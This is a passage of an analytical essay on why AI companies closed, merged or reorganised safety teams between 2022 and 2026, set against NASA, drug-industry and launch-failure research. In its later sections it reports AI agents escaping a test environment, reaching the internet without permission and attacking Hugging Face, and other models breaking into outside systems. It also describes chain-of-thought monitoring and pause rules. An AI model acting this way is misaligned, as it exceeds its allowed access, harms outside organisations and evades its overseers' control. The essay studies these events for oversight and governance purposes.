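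The comparison with voters is weaker, because executives can see more of their safety team's work than voters see of preparedness spending. Companies also have no equivalent of Congress. The White House had to ask Congress publicly to end the hospital programme, and Congress refused. An executive who wants to shrink the safety team may be able to do so immediately, unless the company has protected the team's budget in advance.

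Mistakes in malaria control may also be easier to correct than mistakes in AI safety. A health ministry that stops spraying too soon will usually see cases rise within a few years, and it can start again with tools that worked before. An AI company that cuts its safety team could have no clear sign of its mistake until a disaster happens.

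## What preceded each change to safety teams, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders have to piece together the history of AI safety teams from resignations, leaked memos and brief company statements. Those sources are good enough to compare ten changes between October 2022 and August 2026. Each was a closure, merger or transfer of a whole team, or a cut that removed most of it. The comparison excludes resignations that left the team in place and changes to a company's rules, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

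### Early cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

The earliest of these teams worked on fairness and other everyday harms of software rather than on catastrophes.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its staff on 4 November, including nearly all of a team that studied the ethics of machine learning. Musk said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. In 2021 the team had published evidence that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and that Twitter's recommendations gave right-leaning politicians more reach than left-leaning ones in most of the countries it studied. The team had publicly shown that it found problems, but Musk could dismiss it as part of such broad cuts without judging its work.

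Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers foresee how AI features could harm people. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but in October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the change at a meeting, and reporters later obtained a recording. He said that Microsoft's most senior executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he answered that the pressures were still the same. He also told the staff that responsibility was moving to the product teams, which is the usual argument for embedding safety staff in those teams.

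Microsoft closed what was left of the team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs. Weeks earlier, its new Bing chatbot had produced threats against some users and a declaration of love to a journalist, the kind of problem the team was supposed to foresee. Microsoft kept a larger network of staff working on responsible AI.

In November 2023, Meta split up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that built generative AI products, and the rest moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. It had spent the year reorganising around generative AI, so the move could reflect commercial pressure or a sincere wish to put specialists near the products. Meta didn't say how much time the former team members would still spend on safety, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

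### The computing power that Superalignment did not get

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling future AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

OpenAI's Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power it had been promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets at quarterly meetings. Between meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips, which the company called "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, usually told the team. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

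The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. The New Yorker later reported, in passages quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, that four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips.

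The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the promise covered the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's figure is a share of the company's growing total. If the total had doubled, 1–2% of it would equal 2–4% of the original stock, which is below the 5% reading and far below the 20% one. It would satisfy the reading with a large final allocation, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before making that allocation.

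When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the New Yorker that the commitment had been "a pretty effective retention tool." Researchers on the team believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this.

Company politics probably mattered too. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, was also on the board and voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. The staff revolted, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips got worse after that, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for more. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start. If both are right, neither the initial shortage nor the loss of Sutskever had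 much to do with how dangerous anyone thought AI was.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, the week OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o. Leike resigned within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his reasons on 17 May. He wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was closing the team and reassigning them.

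Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They also described a shift to much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That strategy is reasonable and might have justified a smaller team, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had been turning down the team's requests for months while the promise of 20% still stood.

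Lawfare considered two reasons the team might have become unnecessary, both hard to believe: OpenAI could have learned how to make any AI system safe, or realised that it would never build one smart enough to threaten the world. When OpenAI launched the team, it said that it had no way to control a superintelligent system. On 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after closing the team, it announced that it was training its next frontier model and expected the model to be another step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system as capable as a person across most kinds of work.

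According to Fortune (2024), some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the threat to humanity that worried people like Leike was overhyped. But they didn't work at OpenAI, and its leaders didn't give this view as their reason.

OpenAI's closure of Superalignment fits the prevention paradox badly. It followed a year without a publicly visible safety failure of any size, but the team's work could not have caused that quiet, because the systems it was meant to control did not exist. The team also produced work that managers could see, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. If invisibility were the main danger to a safety team, this one should have been fairly safe. It lost a competition for chips, as the commercial explanation predicts for expensive research on future models.

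### Who stayed, and who could stop a release

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to 16. He thought the removal of three safety-minded directors after the attempt to fire Altman "sort of sealed the deal", and that people focused on AGI safety were losing influence. Over the same months, OpenAI grew from roughly 770 employees in late 2023 to about 1,700 by the autumn of 2024. On those figures, the share working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to about 1%. Both counts of safety staff come from one former employee and exclude the many people at OpenAI who worked on the safety of current products.

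Formal authority, by contrast, grew. The announcement of 28 May 2024 also created a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which had 90 days to prepare its recommendations (Fortune, 2024). The committee has since used its power to delay releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring as a business. Requests for more data had caused further delays, and Kolter recalled no resistance from the company. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee, whose members serve part-time, has its own staff.

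Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI lost much of one kind of safety research and gained a board committee that could stop a model. Seeing both changes requires looking at the company's headcount as well as its governance documents.

### Smaller teams and a change of leaders

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world could cope with very capable AI. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI split up the team. The team's economists went to work for the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024), and Brundage did not say where the other members were going.

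Brundage complained of limits on what OpenAI staff could publish. Fortune noted a similar earlier dispute, in which Altman rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Publishing usually protects a safety team, but a paper that embarrasses the company can harm the team.

The year before this closure was quiet too. Yet Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leadership would not find this controversial. If he was right about the leadership, the executives who split up the team didn't believe the problem had gone away. They may have thought they had plenty of time, or that other teams could do the work. OpenAI never explained its choice well enough for outsiders to know the reason.

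Another OpenAI team, Preparedness, tests models for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It survived but had at least three heads in less than three years. Aleksander Mądry, the first, led it until the middle of 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work, and had moved on by the spring of 2025. Dylan Scandinaro, a later head, no longer held the post by August 2026. Turnover on this scale must make it harder for a team to build influence, though AI researchers change jobs often and OpenAI lost leaders in every part of the company. The ten changes don't include this turnover.

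In February 2026, OpenAI closed its mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. This was a different job from Superalignment's, though Gizmodo described the team as Superalignment's apparent successor. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Five months later, he told colleagues that they would have to manage without a chief futurist. Achiam remarked that the research was wrapping up, so the simplest explanation is that the project was finished.

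Over the preceding year, several families had sued OpenAI over suicides that they blamed partly on ChatGPT, and Andrea Vallone, who led research on how the model should respond to users in distress, had left in late 2025. The lawsuits had little to do with the mission alignment team's work, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI's executives saw 2025 as a year without safety problems.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also gave up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, according to The Information's *Sam Altman told staff he has ceded oversight of OpenAI's safety*. No team closed as a result, but his stated reason, that other work needed the time, was a fairly plain statement of commercial priorities.

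### The order of events in July 2026

OpenAI reorganized its safety teams twice in July 2026. In the same month, its models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. These events were so close together that whether either reorganization followed a quiet period depends on their exact dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, and advise that nobody needs to stop it |
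| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| Week ending 10 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6. Achiam and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, tell colleagues they are leaving. A memo puts the safety teams under a research executive |
| 10 July | Wired reports the memo |
| Weekend of 11 July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose models were responsible |
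| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that they were its own |
| End of July | OpenAI breaks up the Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times |
| 18 August | OpenAI denies having disbanded it |

The dates of the attack and the two disclosures come from Tom's Hardware, and the dates of the earlier warning signs come from Not For Private Gain.

The first reorganization came before the attack, so it can't have been a response to it. The public knew of no such incident at the time. Some people at OpenAI knew its agents were behaving strangely, but nothing published so far shows whether the executives who planned the reorganization had heard about it.

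Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that "the demands on safety continue to increase", according to Zeff, the Wired reporter who saw the memo. Chen said OpenAI was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. OpenAI had also just said that GPT-5.6 showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models.

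Chen argued nearly the reverse of the prevention paradox, in which managers decide that safety needs less attention because things are going well. The memo fits the embedding explanation, since Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. It also fits the commercial explanation, because the coordination problem came from OpenAI's decision to release models faster. Stan noted that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Coordination was now worse than ever, which suggests the first move may not have worked as intended, though the company had also grown and sped up in between.

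Gizmodo offered a generous reading, that a young industry is still working out where in the process it needs safety checks, and said no direct evidence supported a harsher one. That was fair in mid-July, and it still is for this change, because OpenAI hasn't said how many safety staff or chips it had before and after.

### The dispute over Preparedness

News outlets that had repeated the Financial Times report responded to OpenAI's denial in different ways. Engadget accepted it in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), apologised for its earlier story, and wrote that Scandinaro's exit as head was the only change. The Next Web added the denial to its article but left the rest unchanged, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

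Nobody appears to have lost a job, and the leaders for each area of risk all report to Jain. The dispute is over whether they still form a team, which matters because risks can combine. A model that is fairly good at both breaking into networks and improving other models may be more dangerous than either score suggests, so somebody has to look at both. OpenAI says Jain does, but The Next Web objected that no single team now has a complete view of the risks.

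OpenAI changed its safety teams at the end of July, about ten days after it disclosed the most embarrassing safety failure in its history. This timing is the strongest evidence in the record against the prevention paradox, because the failure was obvious to everyone at OpenAI. The evidence would be weaker if executives had already decided on the change as part of the reorganization in Chen's memo and only carried it out in late July. Brockman's explanation suggests that the two changes belonged together. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's technical advances called for "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

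OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its planned share listing could value it at around $1 trillion, and its annualised revenue of about $40 billion trailed Anthropic's estimated $47 billion. The company reportedly described the change to Preparedness as streamlining before the listing. One person told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company wasn't focused enough.

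Executives outside safety also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, among the summer's departures, along with the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams. One source called the departures a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. OpenAI wasn't singling out safety, since it replaced its chief revenue officer in the same month, and a new management team often reorganises for reasons that have little to do with any one department.

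### Google, Anthropic and xAI

In April 2024, Google moved its responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind. Two months earlier, its chatbot Gemini had generated racially diverse pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google had to switch off its ability to generate images of people. Moving safety specialists closer to the people who build the models is a reasonable response to a fault that better testing would have caught. This is the clearest case of a visible failure followed by a change that could have strengthened safety work.

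In August 2026, Google moved its responsibility team, about 90 people, out of Google DeepMind. This looks like a step backward if safety specialists belong near the people who build the models. It makes more sense if the team mostly worked on finished products, which other parts of Google sell. The move did not follow a quiet period for the industry as a whole. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had found that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. The transfer alone does not show whether the team kept its budget and its say over releases, and those facts would determine which explanation fits.

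Anthropic did not close a team when it dropped its pledge to pause, and it has gained from cuts elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead similar research. Lawfare published an argument that people who take AI risk seriously would leave OpenAI only if it had abandoned safety, because they were giving up their best chance to work on the problem. Leike's move slightly weakens that argument, since he could continue the work at Anthropic.

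At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, several safety staff left in early 2026, around the time its chatbot Grok was producing sexualised images of real people without their consent. Former employees told reporters that little remained of a safety team. Musk replied publicly that safety is everybody's job. Those accounts don't show when the team shrank or what it had been before, so xAI isn't one of the ten cases. It would be a poor example of the prevention paradox anyway, because newspapers around the world were reporting the failure while people were leaving.

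### Teams that grew

A list of closures exaggerates the decline of safety work, since some teams grew. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, which amounts to almost doubling in about 20 months.

Microsoft also expanded its responsible AI staff. It had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in the spring of 2023, shortly after it closed the ethics and society team, a central group that questioned product designs. By the end of the year it had more than 400, and more than half of them did this work full-time, up from just over a third. Critics could argue that 400 people spread across product groups may have less influence than 30 in one place, and Microsoft's figures don't measure influence.

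These numbers come from the companies, which have as much reason to advertise growth as to hide cuts. Departing staff have biases too, and until May 2024 those leaving OpenAI also had an unusual reason to stay silent. Kahn described how the company made them sign agreements saying they could lose their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman apologised, said OpenAI had never enforced the clause, and promised to remove it. Anyone who left before then without criticising OpenAI may have had no complaint or may have wanted to keep the shares.

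No one has published a reliable total for safety staff or safety spending across the industry, or even for one large company over several years. The number of safety researchers has probably risen since 2022 while their share of all staff has fallen in some companies, but this is a guess based on a handful of teams.

### How the ten cases divide

The table sorts each case by the explanation that the evidence favours. Some cases fit two explanations about equally well.

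| Change | The year before | What became of the team | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, machine learning ethics, November 2022 | Disputed: the team had itself found faults | Nearly all dismissed | Commercial pressure |
| Microsoft, ethics and society, October 2022 to March 2023 | Quiet before the first cut, a visible failure before the second | From about 30 to 7, then none | Commercial pressure or embedding |
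| Meta, Responsible AI, November 2023 | Disputed | Most moved to generative AI products | Commercial pressure or embedding |
| Google, transfer into DeepMind, April 2024 | Visible failure | Moved closer to the builders | Embedding |
| OpenAI, Superalignment, May 2024 | Quiet | About 25 reassigned, after a shortage of chips | Commercial pressure |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Quiet | Split up | Cannot be judged |
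| OpenAI, mission alignment, February 2026 | Disputed: lawsuits over suicides | Seven reassigned | A finished project |
| OpenAI, safety under research, early July 2026 | Disputed: warning signs inside the company | New reporting line, no figures | Commercial pressure or embedding |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, late July 2026 | Visible failure | Split by subject, no known job losses | Commercial pressure or embedding |
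| Google, transfer out of DeepMind, August 2026 | Visible failures at rivals | About 90 people moved | Cannot be judged |

Two cases fit commercial pressure best, and two fit a justified reorganization best, counting the finished project. Four fit both explanations, and two can't be judged. No case fits the prevention paradox better than it fits a rival explanation.

This classification favors the companies, because it counts Google's first transfer and the end of mission alignment as justified largely on the word of the people who carried them out. A stricter reader would move both to the cases that cannot be judged, bringing that group to four. A reader who trusts the companies even less might put Preparedness under commercial pressure alone. Neither reclassification would add a case of the prevention paradox.

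The paradox could have been one of several causes of a change, but only if the team's work had already prevented harm and nothing had visibly gone wrong for a while. Superalignment and AGI Readiness had such a quiet period, but they were preparing for systems that didn't exist yet. Most of the other teams may have prevented harm from existing products, but their companies had recently had public trouble of some kind. Only Microsoft's first cut clearly meets both conditions, and a senior executive was recorded explaining that decision in terms of speed.

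There are only ten cases, and half of them come from one company. The word "quiet" is also imprecise. A director who worries about biological weapons might consider 2025 quiet despite the lawsuits over ChatGPT, and Google's trouble with pictures of soldiers had nothing to do with catastrophes. If each team's record were compared only with failures of the kind it worked on, several of the disputed years would count as quiet, and more cases could fit the paradox. There would still be no sign that executives took the quiet to mean the teams were unnecessary.

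### Whether quiet supplies the argument for a cut

If commercial pressure motivates a cut to a safety team, executives may justify it by pointing to a lack of incidents. For example, an executive who wants the team's chips for a product could tell colleagues that the risks the team worked on had never materialised.

Executives would avoid saying in public that they cut a safety team because the danger was small or nothing had gone wrong, so their public statements are weak evidence either way. Conversations they didn't expect to become public are more useful, and two are on record. At Microsoft, Montgomery told the ethics team about pressure from above to ship models quickly. At OpenAI, Murati reportedly told Leike that the promise of computing power had never been realistic. Neither appears to have said that the danger was small or that nothing had gone wrong. Two conversations can't rule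 out this reasoning, but it should have come up in them if executives were using it.

Altman's own views seem to have changed more than Murati's or Montgomery's remarks suggest. In 2015, he wrote that a superhuman AI might wipe out humanity while pursuing some other goal. In June 2025, his essay "The Gentle Singularity" compared the alignment problem to social media feeds that keep people scrolling. The New Yorker, as summarised by Tech Brew, quotes him as saying that "my vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

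This is the best evidence that someone with power over safety teams came to see the danger as less pressing. Several years without a disaster may have helped change Altman's mind. Releasing models and seeing how people used them may have too, which would be a legitimate reason. Thezvi gives a less flattering account, in which Altman stressed the danger when that helped attract recruits and played it down when it got in the way of business. If so, he changed his tone for commercial reasons, and the absence of incidents only made his new tone easier to believe.

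A period without visible failures may weaken a safety team more by removing opposition to cuts than by persuading anyone that the risk is small. A product team can win a quarterly contest for chips without disputing the risk, because it can name its launch date, the safety team can't name the date of a disaster, and no director, regulator or reporter is asking about the risk that week. OpenAI's statements after each closure fit this idea. In May 2024, after a year without a visible failure, it told its staff plainly that it was disbanding Superalignment. In August 2026, a month after its models had attacked another company, it insisted that it had not disbanded anything, though it agreed that different leaders now handled each risk. By then, an executive who wanted to shrink a safety team would have had to defend the decision in public.

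## Whether visible failures restore a safety team's standing

If a safety team loses influence in quiet periods because nobody can see what it prevents, it should regain some after a visible failure. Space agencies and drug companies have had enough public failures for researchers to check whether this happens.

### What organisations learn from failed rocket launches

Rocket launch failures are hard to hide, which makes the launch industry a good place to study failure. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, asked whether organisations that launch satellites and spacecraft learn more from success or from failure. They analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had already had failures were less likely to fail later than those with none on record.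 They learned little from past successes.

Madsen and Desai also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, half of a lesson from failure would be gone after about six years, and half of a lesson from success after about eight months. Desai's explanation was that a failure makes executives search for solutions, which puts them in "a more open mindset" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

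These figures may overstate how much organisations learn from failure. Bennett and Snyder's *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) showed that the usual method of studying this can indicate learning where there is none. That method estimates how the chance of failure depends on an organisation's total successes and total failures so far.

Suppose a company has a constant 1% chance of failure and never learns anything. Its record is a series of runs of successes, and nearly every run ends in a failure. Within each run, the failure comes when the count of successes is highest, so the method makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure. But the failure rate doesn't rise over the whole record, so to fit the data, the method must also make each past failure appear to lower the chance of the next one.

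Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts by such a company, six of which failed. The standard method estimated that each failure had lowered the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is more than the entire risk of failure. In their simulations, a statistical test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one nearly half the time. They then used a different method to study how the outcome of one real liver transplant affected the next few, and found little sign that anyone learned from failure.

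They list Madsen and Desai's paper among those that used the standard approach. The finding could still be right, because they did not rerun the rocket data and additional controls can weaken the problem, but the 89% is too uncertain to support a forecast. Even if accurate, it measures only how reliably the rockets flew, and a company can redesign a faulty valve after an explosion without giving its safety engineers any more say over the next launch.

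### Drug companies that became careful and then stopped

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, looked more directly at what companies pay attention to. They argued that a serious error pushes a company toward safety and away from other goals, such as innovation. In their account, this effect weakens until the company makes another error. They developed the theory from two Space Shuttle disasters and tested it on every drug company that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

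Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious drug error in those years, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. Such errors can force a company to withdraw a drug or add a prominent warning to its label. After their errors, these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more, and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. Over time, they became less cautious again.

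Haunschild and colleagues attribute the forgetting to experienced employees leaving, new executives arriving, investors becoming impatient, companies reorganising, and people growing complacent after a long spell without serious errors. Only the complacency is an example of the prevention paradox, since the other causes would weaken a safety team even if everyone still thought the danger was real.

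Patents and clinical trials are indirect measures of a company's priorities. A company that has just withdrawn a profitable drug may file fewer patents because it has less money, and it may run more trials because a regulator expects them. But a rise followed by a decline is what one would expect if failures give safety work only temporary support. Polidoro said that nothing in the sample showed a company doing equally well at safety and at competing goals. If that is generally true, colleagues lose whatever a safety team gains after a failure, and they will want it back.

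### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission under William Rogers found that NASA's safety system had been "silent" as engineers learned of problems with a seal. It also suggested that past success was part of the reason managers had forgotten the Shuttle was still experimental.

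After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission wanted NASA to have an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but withheld the authority (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, *Why The Accident Occurred*, 2003). Each space flight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. So even after seven astronauts died, NASA's central safety staff got only part of what the investigators thought they needed.

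The Shuttle flew again in September 1988. In early 1991, NASA announced that it would cut the Shuttle's budget by 3–5% a year for five years. The board says NASA was reacting to a perception that it had done too much in response to the Rogers Commission. One complaint was that many layers of inspections had made the safety programme bloated and expensive. By 1994 NASA had reduced the Shuttle's operating costs by 21%. An outside review that year found that most of the savings came from efficiencies and did not significantly affect the programme's basic capabilities.

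A committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, went further in March 1995, calling the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that NASA could manage with considerably less oversight. It also advised NASA to "restructure and reduce" its safety, reliability and quality work, without reducing safety. NASA's own Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps."

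NASA mostly followed the committee's advice. It gave a private contractor responsibility for much of the Shuttle's operation, including some safety inspections that NASA employees had done. The total Shuttle workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, a drop of 42%, and the number of civil servants working on the Shuttle at headquarters fell from 120 to 12. These figures include everybody from technicians to managers, so they don't show how many safety staff left. But the director of the Kennedy Space Center, Roy Bridges, threatened to resign unless NASA reversed the cuts to his workforce, especially the cuts to people involved with safety.

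In 1996, NASA also moved management of the Shuttle from headquarters back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston, undoing a reform it had made after *Challenger*. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, objected that ten years without a mishap showed the reformed structure worked. Kraft's committee had taken the lack of accidents as a reason to relax oversight. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, heard O'Connor out several times but went ahead with the move, and O'Connor resigned.

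This is the best-documented case in which people used a period without major failures to argue for less safety work. NASA was also short of money, so the prevention paradox only partly explains the cuts. The agency's budget lost 13% of its purchasing power between 1993 and 2002, while it was building the International Space Station. In 1994, the White House insisted that any overruns on the station come out of the human space flight budget, and the Shuttle was the only other large programme in it. The Shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade. Goldin would probably have looked for savings in the Shuttle programme whatever Kraft's committee had said, but the claim that the Shuttle was mature made them easier to defend.

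The record of safe flights was weaker evidence than the committee suggested. In 1989, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had put the Shuttle's reliability at between 97% and 99%. The Shuttle then flew safely 87 times between the two disasters. If its true reliability was 99%, the chance of 87 successes in a row was 42%, and if it was 98%, 17%. This was some reason to think the Shuttle had become safer, but the run could easily have happened without any improvement, and Kraft's committee had seen only part of it.

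*Columbia* broke up in early 2003 with seven people on board, after a piece of insulating foam damaged it during launch. It was the second orbiter lost in 113 Shuttle flights, a reliability of 98.2%, which is close to the middle of the 1989 range. As late as September 2001, a NASA official had testified that the agency had cut the risk by more than a factor of five.

NASA also had a near miss in 2002, when foam came off during a launch of the Shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA barely investigated. After the *Columbia* disaster, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews. Desai attributed the difference to NASA counting one flight as a success and the other as a failure. People in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments likewise judged near misses by their outcomes.

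The Columbia Accident Investigation Board again found a "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left safety staff without enough people, independence or authority. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at a hint of trouble, but the board found that this wasn't true in practice. It doubted that a second disaster would change NASA for good. The board had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

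NASA's history also shows that an organisation can restore safety work without a disaster. By early 2000, internal and external studies had persuaded the agency that its workforce cuts had gone too far. It stopped the cuts and said its space flight centres would immediately hire several hundred people. Evidence of overwork and missing skills had changed the policy three years before the *Columbia* accident, though this was not enough to prevent it.

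### What OpenAI changed after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which the company called a "warning shot". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows there were earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were communicating with each other and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's discovery was, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

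OpenAI already had systems that could have caught the problem, but it hadn't switched them on for those tests. These systems monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

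The response was much larger than anything the May warning had produced. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and let work resume only after reviewing it case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company said the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

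Monitoring became mandatory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

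Under that last rule, OpenAI's staff can stop a model without first proving that it is dangerous. Before the *Challenger* launch, by contrast, NASA had made a contractor prove that it was unsafe to fly, according to the Rogers Commission. A safety researcher at OpenAI who is still unsure after half an hour has the company's written backing for a pause, even if the run is expensive and behind schedule.

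OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. It gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to the new, more secure computing environments, while other projects waited. It promised clearer rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it. It began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, according to Constantin.

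The attack was only part of the reason for this response. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and its statement gives both that finding and the attack as reasons for slowing down. Since 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had required safeguards for critical-level models during development as well as before release. Part of the response therefore followed from an existing rule and a test that worked. For instance, OpenAI started monitoring all use of Astra with tools because of the 7 August finding. It later extended this monitoring to Astra's public release, "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI.

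The strongest sign that safety tests still carried weight came at the end of September, when OpenAI cancelled the launch of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The finding changed an important commercial decision even though the model had not visibly failed or harmed anyone outside the company. The attack in July may still have made the finding harder to dismiss. OpenAI had already been publicly embarrassed that summer and was preparing to sell shares, so its executives had financial as well as ethical reasons to avoid another embarrassment.

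### The monitoring cost and the 2023 pledge

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of what it monitors. In 2023, the company promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured, and never came close to delivering it. The monitoring estimate is relative to the work being monitored, not to the company's compute, so it doesn't show that safety work has since received the promised share.

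| | Superalignment pledge, 2023 | Monitoring, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of what | All the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | The computing power used to run the monitored models |
| Purpose | Research on controlling future systems | Watching current models as they work |
| Who decides how to use it | The team's researchers | Mostly fixed by the monitoring rules |
| What happens as OpenAI grows | The amount stays the same | The amount grows with the monitored work |

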